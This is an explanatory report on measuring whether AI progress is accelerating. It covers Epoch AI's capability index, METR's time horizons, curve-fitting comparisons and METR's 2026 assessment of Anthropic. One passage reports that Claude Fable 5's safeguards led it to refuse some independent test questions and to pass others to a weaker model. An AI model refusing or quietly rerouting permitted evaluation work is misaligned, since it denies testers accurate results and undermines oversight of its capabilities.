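# Is AI progress accelerating, and has any earlier technology improved as fast?

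## What acceleration means and how it is measured

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means that AI systems can solve more problems, finish longer jobs, or do the same work at a lower price. Many researchers, and some of the companies that build these systems, now claim that this progress is getting faster, so that what used to take two years takes one. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* after eleven weeks of work on internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR estimated that test scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Whether such claims are true, and whether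 any earlier technology improved as fast, depends heavily on what one counts as progress and what one compares it with.

### Level, rate and acceleration

The level of a technology is its performance on some measure at a given date, such as the top speed of the fastest aircraft in 1940. The rate of progress is how much that level improves per year. Acceleration is an increase in that rate, so a technology can improve quickly for decades without accelerating. People who say that AI is accelerating often mean only that the newest model is impressive, which describes the level, or that better models keep arriving, which describes the rate.

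For most technologies, it is natural to express the rate of improvement as a factor. A quantity grows exponentially if it grows by the same factor every year, even if that factor is small, as with a savings account at 2% interest. If a measure starts at L₀ and doubles every T months, it reaches L₀ × 2^(t/T) after t months, and its growth rate is constant and determined by the doubling time T.

Suppose a measure doubles every 7 months, and later every 4 months. At first it doubles 12/7, or about 1.71, times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^1.71, or about 3.3, per year. Later it doubles three times a year, so the yearly factor is 2³ = 8. The speed-up factor is the later number of doublings per year divided by the earlier number, which is 3/1.71 = 1.75, or simply 7/4. Three doublings used to take 21 months and now take 12, so one year now brings as much progress as 1.75 years did before.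 Dividing the yearly growth factors instead (8/3.3, about 2.4) doesn't measure this speed-up. A speed-up factor of 2 would mean two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year. *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, by Rodriguez, says that Anthropic treats a factor of 2 as a threshold by which it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

On a logarithmic scale, each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. The slope of the line is the rate of progress, and acceleration appears as an upward bend. On an ordinary chart, even steady exponential growth seems to stay flat for a long time and then shoot upwards, at a point that depends on the period the chart covers. Fox notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that a 2024 change of trend in METR's best-known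 chart is easier to see on a logarithmic axis.

Acceleration is still hard to judge by eye. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd plots the combined revenue of the leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) on a logarithmic chart, and the line looks pretty straight even though growth sped up. Revenue grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and, annualised, 8 in the part of 2026 that he covers, so the doubling time fell from roughly 7 months to 5.4 and then 4. Growth is superexponential when each doubling takes less time than the one before. Todd's breakdown also shows that total revenue can grow this way without any one company speeding up. OpenAI had been growing by 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic by about 10 times, so the total's growth rate moved towards Anthropic's as Anthropic's share of revenue increased.

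The claim that growth will stay superexponential is much stronger than the claim that its pace changed once. If the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 months. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the pattern has to fail before then. A measure whose doubling time drops once, from 7 months to 4, has also accelerated, but its growth is exponential again after the change.

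Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared both kinds of curve in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight curves to the early part of each of four series of AI results and checked how well each curve predicted the later part. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. On three of the four series, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, with a jump and a steeper slope for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Several curves that keep steepening also did well. So the pace rose on those three measures, but it is unclear whether it is still rising.

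### The problem of the vertical axis

All of this requires a meaningful unit of measurement, such as kilometres per hour or dollars per genome, and AI capability has none. Developers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score, but models score very highly on each new benchmark almost as soon as it appears. Somebody then writes a harder one, whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. As Second Thoughts wrote in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, this leaves no measure on which to draw a long trend line.

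Even within one benchmark, the score is a poor guide to the size of a gain. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that a claim about speed needs an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount more, as one more degree Celsius does. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but hardly 50% better, and nobody could say whether the step from 4 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 8. Scores like these can rank performance, but they can't show acceleration, because that requires comparing the sizes of gains.

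Elo ratings, familiar from chess, give a 100-point lead the same meaning anywhere on the scale, but they measure only strength relative to other players. If player A has the rating S_A and player B the rating S_B, A beats B with probability 1/(1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400)), so a lead of 100 points means about a 64% chance of winning. Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction. A player can also win reliably with only a small advantage. Lewis imagines Alice, who is 10% more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1% will hire Alice almost every time, while one who can detect only differences of 50% will often hire Bob. The Elo gap between them would be large with the first employer and small with the second, even though neither Alice nor Bob has changed.

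Because individual benchmarks are short-lived, Epoch AI combines many of them into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is an S-shaped (logistic) function of the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D: score = σ(α(C − D)), where α is larger for benchmarks that separate similar models sharply. The index's zero and unit are arbitrary, and Epoch AI chose them so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 150. On the original scale, GPT-5 scored 2.7.

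When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. METR (2026) notes that this is not how long a model can work on its own. If that correspondence holds, models that gain a steady 15 points a year on the ECI double their time horizon three times a year, an eightfold increase. The same progress then looks linear on the ECI and exponential on METR's measure.

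Lewis thinks that neither axis measures capability. If hours of task length did measure it, the step from Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of 293 minutes, to its successor Opus 4.6, with 719, would be a gain of 426 minutes, more than everything AI research had achieved up to and including Opus 4.5. He suspects that the exponential trend reflects human work more than AI. The time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, so steady gains in the difficulty AI can handle appear as exponential gains in minutes. A defender of the hours axis could say that it measures economic value, since employers pay for labour by the hour and a system that handles jobs twice as long may well be worth twice as much. But economic value is only loosely connected to results on METR's fairly tidy software tasks.

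Epoch AI grants that absolute slopes on the ECI are meaningless but holds that relative changes in slope still indicate faster or slower progress. The mathematics partly supports this. Moving the scale's zero leaves slopes unchanged, and changing its unit multiplies them all by the same number, so the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one stays the same. Stretching the scale unevenly changes that ratio and can turn a straight line into a curve. But a smooth stretch can't create a sharp break in the trend, because the best model's score is nearly the same just before and just after the break, so the stretch multiplies both slopes there by the same amount. A gradual bend may therefore be an artefact of the scale, but a sharp break in the trend of a fixed measure must have another cause.

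The apparent acceleration might come from combining different kinds of tests in one measure. METR's test suite combines very short software tasks with much longer ones, and Lewis observes that progress on it sped up at a score of about 25%, near the point where the short tasks give way to the long ones. If the long tasks separate similar models more sharply, as he argues, steady improvement would produce a faster rise from there on. The ECI may have the same flaw. Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 lean towards mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are good at, and in the fitted index they separate similar models about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as older benchmarks do.

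The fourth series in Epoch AI's study is consistent with this explanation, since it comes from a single benchmark, WeirdML, and shows no acceleration. Epoch AI explains the result differently. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting on which developers have not focused their recent training, and the series includes only about a year of data on earlier models. Lewis calls his case far from conclusive, because a real acceleration, correctly measured, would produce the same data. But he has weakened a common argument for acceleration, which is that the ECI and the time horizon both started rising faster in 2024. If a change in the tests caused both shifts, their agreement adds little evidence.

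### Improvement and adoption

Popular comparisons of AI with the telephone or the internet often avoid these difficulties by measuring adoption, such as users gained per month, instead of improvement. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* mentions a famous example of each kind of chart. Gordon Moore, cofounder of Intel, tracked improvement in the density of components on a computer chip, which he saw doubling roughly every year. Mary Meeker, a stock analyst, tracked adoption by charting the growth of e-commerce, online advertising and mobile phones during the internet boom. A telephone network can add millions of subscribers in a year without the telephones getting any better. Adoption also depends on what is already in place. A chatbot can reach anyone who has a phone and a connection, whereas the early telephone companies had to run a wire to each house. The number of possible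 users is also limited, so adoption's yearly growth factor must eventually fall, however good the product becomes.

Technical measures and practical effects can also diverge within AI. Lewis thinks that coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming jobs largely by themselves, have already transformed software engineering, at least in a small way, while the time horizon stayed on its existing trend. Revenue of the kind Todd plots rises when models improve, but also when more customers hear of them. Lewis considers money the least bad measure of AI's significance because it at least tracks something people care about. This justifies tracking revenue, but it is a weak reason to plot it alongside the density of components on a chip.

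A list of inventions doesn't yield a factor of improvement per year either, because it doesn't measure the size of each advance, and whoever compiles it decides how many recent ones to include. In Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023), Max Roser draws a timeline on which 2.4 million years separate the first stone tools from the control of fire, and 66 years separate the Wright brothers' first flight from the Moon landing. These gaps leave little doubt that technology as a whole changes faster now than it did in the Stone Age.

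### What a fair comparison requires

Comparing AI with computer chips or DNA sequencing requires the same kind of measure for both, because yearly factors depend on the measure, even when two measures describe the same object. If the spacing between components on a chip halves, the number of components per square millimetre quadruples, so density doubles twice for each halving of spacing. This difference does not affect the speed-up factor, because the extra doublings appear in both the earlier and the later period. Asking whether a technology has accelerated is therefore safer than asking which of two technologies is improving faster. For the second question, the cleanest measure is often the price of the same performance at different dates.

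Tests and ordinary work can also show different rates of improvement for the same technology. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's data on its own internal tasks. Naam finds that the length of real tasks AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict.

A speed-up factor also needs a stated baseline period. Epoch AI found that the ECI rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after, a factor of 1.9. Another Epoch AI analysis compared 14 points a year since September 2024 with 6 for models without reasoning, a factor of 2.3. For the time horizon, Epoch AI estimates an acceleration of only 40%, a factor of 1.4, starting in October 2024. A slow baseline period makes the speed-up look larger. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)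 reports that METR acknowledges growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low.

How long a rate lasted also matters. A few months of data prove little when the measurements are noisy. METR's confidence interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which is why Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, could not tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real. Biologists face a related problem, since rates of evolution tend to come out higher over short intervals than over long ones. The total improvement also depends on duration. Eightfold growth each year for two years multiplies a measure by 64, while doubling every two years for fifty years multiplies it by more than 33 million.

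METR and the Forecasting Research Institute wrote a question that meets these demands for *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). They asked forecasters whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would require growth three times as fast, sustained over two full years. Effective compute is the computing power that older methods would need to match a newer model. If a newer model uses twice the computing power, and its methods halve the computing needed for a given performance, its effective compute is four times as large.

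## AI benchmark results from 2019 to 2026

Arguments that AI progress is accelerating rely mostly on two long series of test results, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. No single benchmark stays useful long enough to show a long-term trend, so the ECI links benchmarks through models tested on several of them, and METR ranks tasks by how long they take people.

### How the ECI joins many tests

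A benchmark can distinguish between models only in the middle of its range, because models that are too weak for it all score 0% and models that are strong enough all score close to 100%. Epoch AI, working with researchers from Google DeepMind, extends the comparison by using models that took more than one test. Suppose model B scores 80% on an easy test and 10% on a hard one. The gap indicates how much harder the second test is, so Epoch AI can compare model A, which took only the easy test, with model C, which took only the hard one. In practice, a computer estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope (how sharply scores rise with capability) together, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores.

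Under the formula from the previous section, score = σ(α(C − D)), a benchmark is most informative about models whose capability C is close to its difficulty D. If α = 0.2 per ECI point, a model with C equal to D scores 50%, and a model 5 ECI points better scores 73%. A model 20 ECI points above D scores 98%, and another 5 points raise its score to only 99%, a difference that ordinary noise would hide. The ECI scores of the newest models therefore depend heavily on the few tests that these models still partly fail.

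Epoch AI's index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and uses at least four scores per model. Globaia, a site that charts the index, points out that old scores can shift by a few points because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in. In one edition, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. In a later edition, GPT-5.2 led by 153.3 to 153.1. Differences of a point or two between models therefore mean little. A single score also can't show that a model is strong in one field and weak in another, and developers can train a model for popular tests without improving it overall.

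### How METR gets from human working time to a time horizon

METR needed some tasks easy enough for GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and others hard enough to test models that write complex programs. It therefore combined three sets of tasks. Second Thoughts describes two of them, including one with 66 single-step jobs that take software developers 1 to 30 seconds, and RE-Bench, which has problems on which most experts make some progress when given 8 hours.

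METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, then has a model attempt the same tasks. It fits a falling S-shaped curve to the model's success rates, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. One way to write such a curve is p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls off. The chance of success is 80% where (t/h)^b = 1/4, so with b = 1 a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours. If b stays the same from model to model, both horizons double at the same pace. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR's 80% chart shows a similar rate of improvement at much shorter task lengths.

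Witkin also objects that the human times come from a very small and unrepresentative group of METR's peers. This is a serious problem for judging whether a model can do a day's work, but it matters less for judging whether progress is accelerating. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, every horizon would be double its correct length, but the doubling time would be the same. The trend would be wrong only if that ratio changed with task length.

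### The two series

All but two of the index values in the table come from Epoch AI's September 2026 edition. GPT-3.5's value comes from an older edition, and GPT-6 Astra's comes from Epoch AI's later scoring of that model. The time horizons are rounded figures that Lee took from METR's chart in April 2026. A dash means that Lee gives no time horizon for that model.

| Model | Release | ECI | 50% time horizon |
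|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.3 | 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 12 hours |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | – |
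| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

The time horizon doubled about every 194 days from GPT-4 to o1, every 107 days from o1 to GPT-5, and every 91 days from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6. These are rough figures from pairs of models, but METR's fits to the whole series show the same speedup. Version 1.1 of its estimates, released in January 2026 with more tasks than the original, gives a doubling time of about 196 days for all data since 2019, 131 days for data since 2023, and 89 days for data since 2024 (METR 2026). These are equivalent to growth by factors of 3.6, 6.9 and 17 per year.

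These doubling times depend on which tasks METR uses. During 2025, METR measured new models on the original tasks and found a rate of increase consistent with the historical trend. With the larger set of tasks, most individual estimates stayed within their old confidence intervals, but the trend changed. The 89-day figure has not become standard. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth per year.

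The ECI can be used to check the steepest part of METR's series. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 5 points higher than GPT-5, which corresponds roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. That would put its time horizon at about 6 hours, but METR estimated 12. METR's confidence interval starts at 5 hours, so the two measures don't contradict each other, but the ECI doesn't support the idea that there was a leap in early 2026.

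### The break of 2024

Epoch AI first reported an acceleration, beginning in April 2024, in an analysis of data up to December 2025. It had extended the index back to December 2021 to get a longer baseline, but warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. For example, DeepMind's Gopher, from December 2021, scores 104, with an interval of 82 to 110. The earlier rate of about 8 points a year is therefore much less certain than the later rate of about 15.

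The earlier rate also averages over an uneven period. The index rose by about 7 points in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by only 1.4 points in the thirteen months between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The apparent break in April 2024 is partly the end of this slowdown.

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI tested for acceleration more carefully, on four measures. The first two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The third was an index of mathematical ability, which Epoch AI built from individual questions in several competitions and benchmarks, including its own very difficult FrontierMath. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that a model must solve by writing working code. Epoch AI corrected the WeirdML scores for guessing and for questions on which a perfect score is out of reach, using the formula (raw − guessing)/(maximum − guessing).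 If guessing earns 25% and the highest possible score is 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%.

Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is the measure, t is the number of years since the first observation, and the other letters are fitted parameters.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | The pace never changes |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own starting level and their own steady pace |
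| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break between them | The pace changes at most once, on a date the data determine |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | The pace keeps rising, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | The pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | The pace rises by the same percentage each year |
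| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The measure becomes infinite at the date t₀ |

Because the time horizon enters as a logarithm, the exponential curve there means that even the growth rate grows exponentially.

A curve with more adjustable parameters nearly always fits past data more closely, even if it predicts future data no better. Epoch AI therefore used expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured the error in the curve's predictions for later models. It then added the next model and repeated the process until the end of the data. Before looking at the results, it chose the average error over the following six months as its main criterion, as a compromise between shorter forecasts, which would be uninteresting, and longer ones, which would need more data than was available.

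The frequency of releases could have distorted the result, since a company that publishes small updates every month adds more points to the chart than one that publishes a big update every year. To address this, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways: only record-setting models, only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the best score available on each day, and a daily series that rises evenly from one record to the next. It also removed single observations, or blocks of a tenth of the daily data, to see whether a different curve would then fit best.

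On the three measures other than WeirdML V2, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models were the best predictor, and the reasoning line rose roughly two to three times as fast. The three measures that sped up overlap, since they all rely heavily on programming and mathematics.

### Why reasoning models might have caused it

Reasoning models owe much of their strength to reinforcement learning. A model tries many times to solve a problem, an automatic check marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. OpenAI released the first such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models rises 14 points a year, while its line for other models rises 6. The reasoning line was already almost 5 points higher when o1-mini appeared. By the end of February 2025, when the series for non-reasoning models ends,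 the gap had grown to about 8 points, more than a year of progress at the slower rate.

The dates fit this explanation only loosely. The break in Epoch AI's first analysis came about five months before o1-preview, and non-reasoning models also began improving faster. Their best score rose 10 points in less than eleven months, from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, compared with 1.4 points in the previous thirteen months. The line with a slope of 6 covers both periods, so it doesn't show this difference. Each score has an error of several points, so the contrast is probably less extreme than it looks, but something seems to have improved before models began to reason at length.

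Epoch AI itself calls the division imperfect. Within the same few months, developers increased the computing power that models use while answering, relied more on reinforcement learning in the later stages of training, and taught models to write out their reasoning. The benchmark data can't separate the effects of these changes. The steady pace on WeirdML V2 is consistent with the view that reinforcement learning mattered most, but this is weak evidence because the record of earlier models is short.

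### Tasks that a computer can't mark

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as proofs, sums and code that has to pass tests. Benchmarks tend to use the same kind of task because automatic marking takes little work. Researchers therefore measure models most in the fields where training improves them fastest, and the speed-up for AI in general could be a good deal smaller than the ECI suggests.

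METR acknowledges several other differences between its tasks and ordinary work, which Witkin lists. A computer scores every task, no task involves cooperating or competing with other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and very few carry a severe penalty for a mistake. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal work also suggests that METR's tasks differ from ordinary work.

In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations of public models, including much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, according to Newsroom America, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people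 at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results show low performance but provide very little evidence about how quickly it is improving. Measuring the pace of progress is difficult when nearly every attempt at a benchmark fails, as it is when nearly every attempt succeeds. Models that produce no useful evaluations today may produce several next year, and METR would need results from successive models on the same tasks to know whether that is fast.

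There is some evidence of rapid gains outside mathematics and programming. On RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic says the model also improved at robot tasks it was never explicitly trained on. This weakens the claim that models improve only at tasks their developers train them on. But a simulator can automatically check whether a robot arm has completed a task, so the result is little evidence of better judgment, and two scores on one benchmark can't establish an acceleration.

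### What an hour of difficulty is worth

The time horizon also assumes that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped this assumption and re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, fitting a flexible curve that relates human time to difficulty for AI. The curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

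This correction seems to strengthen the case for acceleration. The best models crossed most of the curve's flat stretch between GPT-4, with a horizon of 4 minutes, and o1, with a horizon of 40 minutes. Their horizon grew tenfold in those 21 months, but the difficulty they could handle rose comparatively little. The later growth from 40 minutes to 12 hours took 14 months and was on the steeper part of the curve. Measured in difficulty, progress before o1 was therefore slower than METR's chart suggests, and the contrast with the later period is larger. This is only a rough indication, because it applies Fithian's curve to METR's published horizons, which a full recalculation would also change.

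The newest models are hard to measure mainly because there are too few long tasks. METR's method needs both tasks that a model solves and tasks that it fails, because the curve's crossing point lies between them. The original tasks mostly took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's February progress report (METR 2026). Once a model solves nearly all of them, the estimate depends on so few failures that one more success or failure can move it by hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks. This lower bound is compatible with a doubling time of six months, three months, or much less.

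*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because its safeguards led it to refuse some test questions and pass others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, this happened with every question. If testers record Opus 4.8's answers as Fable 5's, Fable 5's score will tend to be too low. Public results could then understate any acceleration in the newest models.

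### Whether the pace has risen again

On the public ECI, the pace has stayed close to the rate it reached in 2024. The record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini (September 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025), and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). Epoch AI, using data up to the start of September 2026, describes the whole period as linear, at 14 points a year. Its line predicted a score of 165.3 on GPT-6 Astra's release date, with a 90% interval from 162 to 171, and the model scored 167. From GPT-5 to Astra, the rate is about 16 points a year, which is slightly higher but well within the noise.

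In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but detecting one in real data is probably harder. At twice the usual 14 points a year, the record would be only 3.5 points above the old trend line after three months. A single new model could score that high without any acceleration, since the upper edge of Epoch AI's interval for one model was about 5 points above the line in mid-2026. It would take several good models, or a longer period, to be confident that the pace had doubled. A doubling that began in late 2025 should have been visible by September 2026, but one that began in summer 2026 might not have been.

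The ECI showed no sign of a slowdown by September 2026, which also counts, so far, against the expectation that the faster pace will be brief. The argument for a slowdown is that reinforcement learning began with a very small share of the computing power used in training. If the share is 2%, a company can increase reinforcement learning tenfold while raising its total use of computing power by only 18%. Once the share has reached half, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Reinforcement learning can then grow only about as fast as total computing power, and progress that came from scaling it up should slow down. This argument is plausible, and two years of steady progress don't refute it, because the slowdown would come only after the share had become large.

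A new model can also be a large improvement for one company but a small one for the industry. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi rejects a reading of Anthropic's public models in which Mythos was a single step up and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. He does so because Anthropic's unreleased models also show faster progress. Epoch AI's public series, which doesn't include those models, fits the single-step reading well. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 157.7 in late May 2026, and Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, scored 162.5 less than two weeks later. Much of that gain of almost 5 points closed Anthropic's gap with OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 161.7 in April, so the industry's top score rose by less than 1 point.

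## Measurements from inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Public indices can only include models that outsiders can test. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and they never release some of them. Finding out whether progress sped up during 2026 therefore requires the companies' own data. METR tried to do this for Anthropic in an assessment published on 5 November 2026.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount, code production and internal surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. METR didn't ask to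 try the unreleased models itself. It took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

The team doesn't seem to have been aiming for a high estimate. Zvi notes that METR had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

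### Where the figure of 1.9 comes from

METR measured the pace with AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Todd couldn't get a clear account of how the two indexes differ, but his best guess is that Anthropic's includes more coding and more multi-step tasks, while Epoch AI's gives more weight to mathematics. METR's main analysis of AECI gave the factor of 1.9 since October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as writing that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

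The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This is the problem of the vertical axis again, since stretching a scale unevenly can bend a straight line. A factor of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the benchmark scores alone don't settle whether progress is accelerating.

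Most of METR's team, using the index and other evidence, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Some of the team disagreed with the conclusion.

### What the unreleased models add

As the previous section described, Anthropic's public models are consistent with a single step up. Such a step is easy to mistake for acceleration. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year, and then one model adds an extra 10 points at once. The index gains 25 points that year, about 1.7 times the usual amount, but returns to its old pace the next year. Only later results can show whether a jump was a single step or a lasting change.

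Some of that later evidence comes from the unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. These models make a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump. According to Infobae, METR said its estimate is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic gave in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes these newer models.

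A one-time jump and a lasting change in slope can also occur together. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) fitted METR's data in several ways and found that a jump at the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, matched quite well. Researchers need time to put a better model to use, so dprkay also tried starting the steeper slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, which gave a ratio of 1.69. On this reading, the pace was closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and may have reached double only recently. These are an amateur's fits to a few noisy points, but they show how much the answer depends on where the slope is allowed to change. Anthropic's own estimates from the spring also depended on this choice. The slope rose by a factor of 1.86 with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and by 4.28 with the break one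 model later, at Opus 4.6.

Another reason to doubt that the whole industry has doubled its pace is that the factor fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR's possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier figures are too low and that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Naam adds that much of the public acceleration was Anthropic catching up with the leaders. That source of extra speed disappears once Anthropic reaches them.

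### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that training compute didn't cause the acceleration. METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimates that compute grows about threefold a year, which helps to keep models improving. But steady growth in compute supports a steady pace of improvement. To explain a faster pace, compute would have had to start growing faster, and METR ruled that out. METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because research tends to yield less as the easy improvements run out, so a lab would need much more of some other input to speed up.

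METR guesses that AI labour accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, though other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher told METR that testing an idea used to require a day or two of programming, so some experiments never happened, but staff now try far more ideas. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers reported "signs of life".

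The 80% figure is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff have no consensus on it. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of those two called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favours a non-AI factor that Anthropic has redacted, as dprkay noticed. Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Higher spending and greater use of AI partly overlap as explanations, because a company that spends more on AI agents for its researchers raises both.

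### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to cut any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The cuts included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better the training methods have become) and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could say where the cuts mattered to its conclusions, but it couldn't describe what was removed. It also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

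Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other labs how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it is hard to know exactly by how much.

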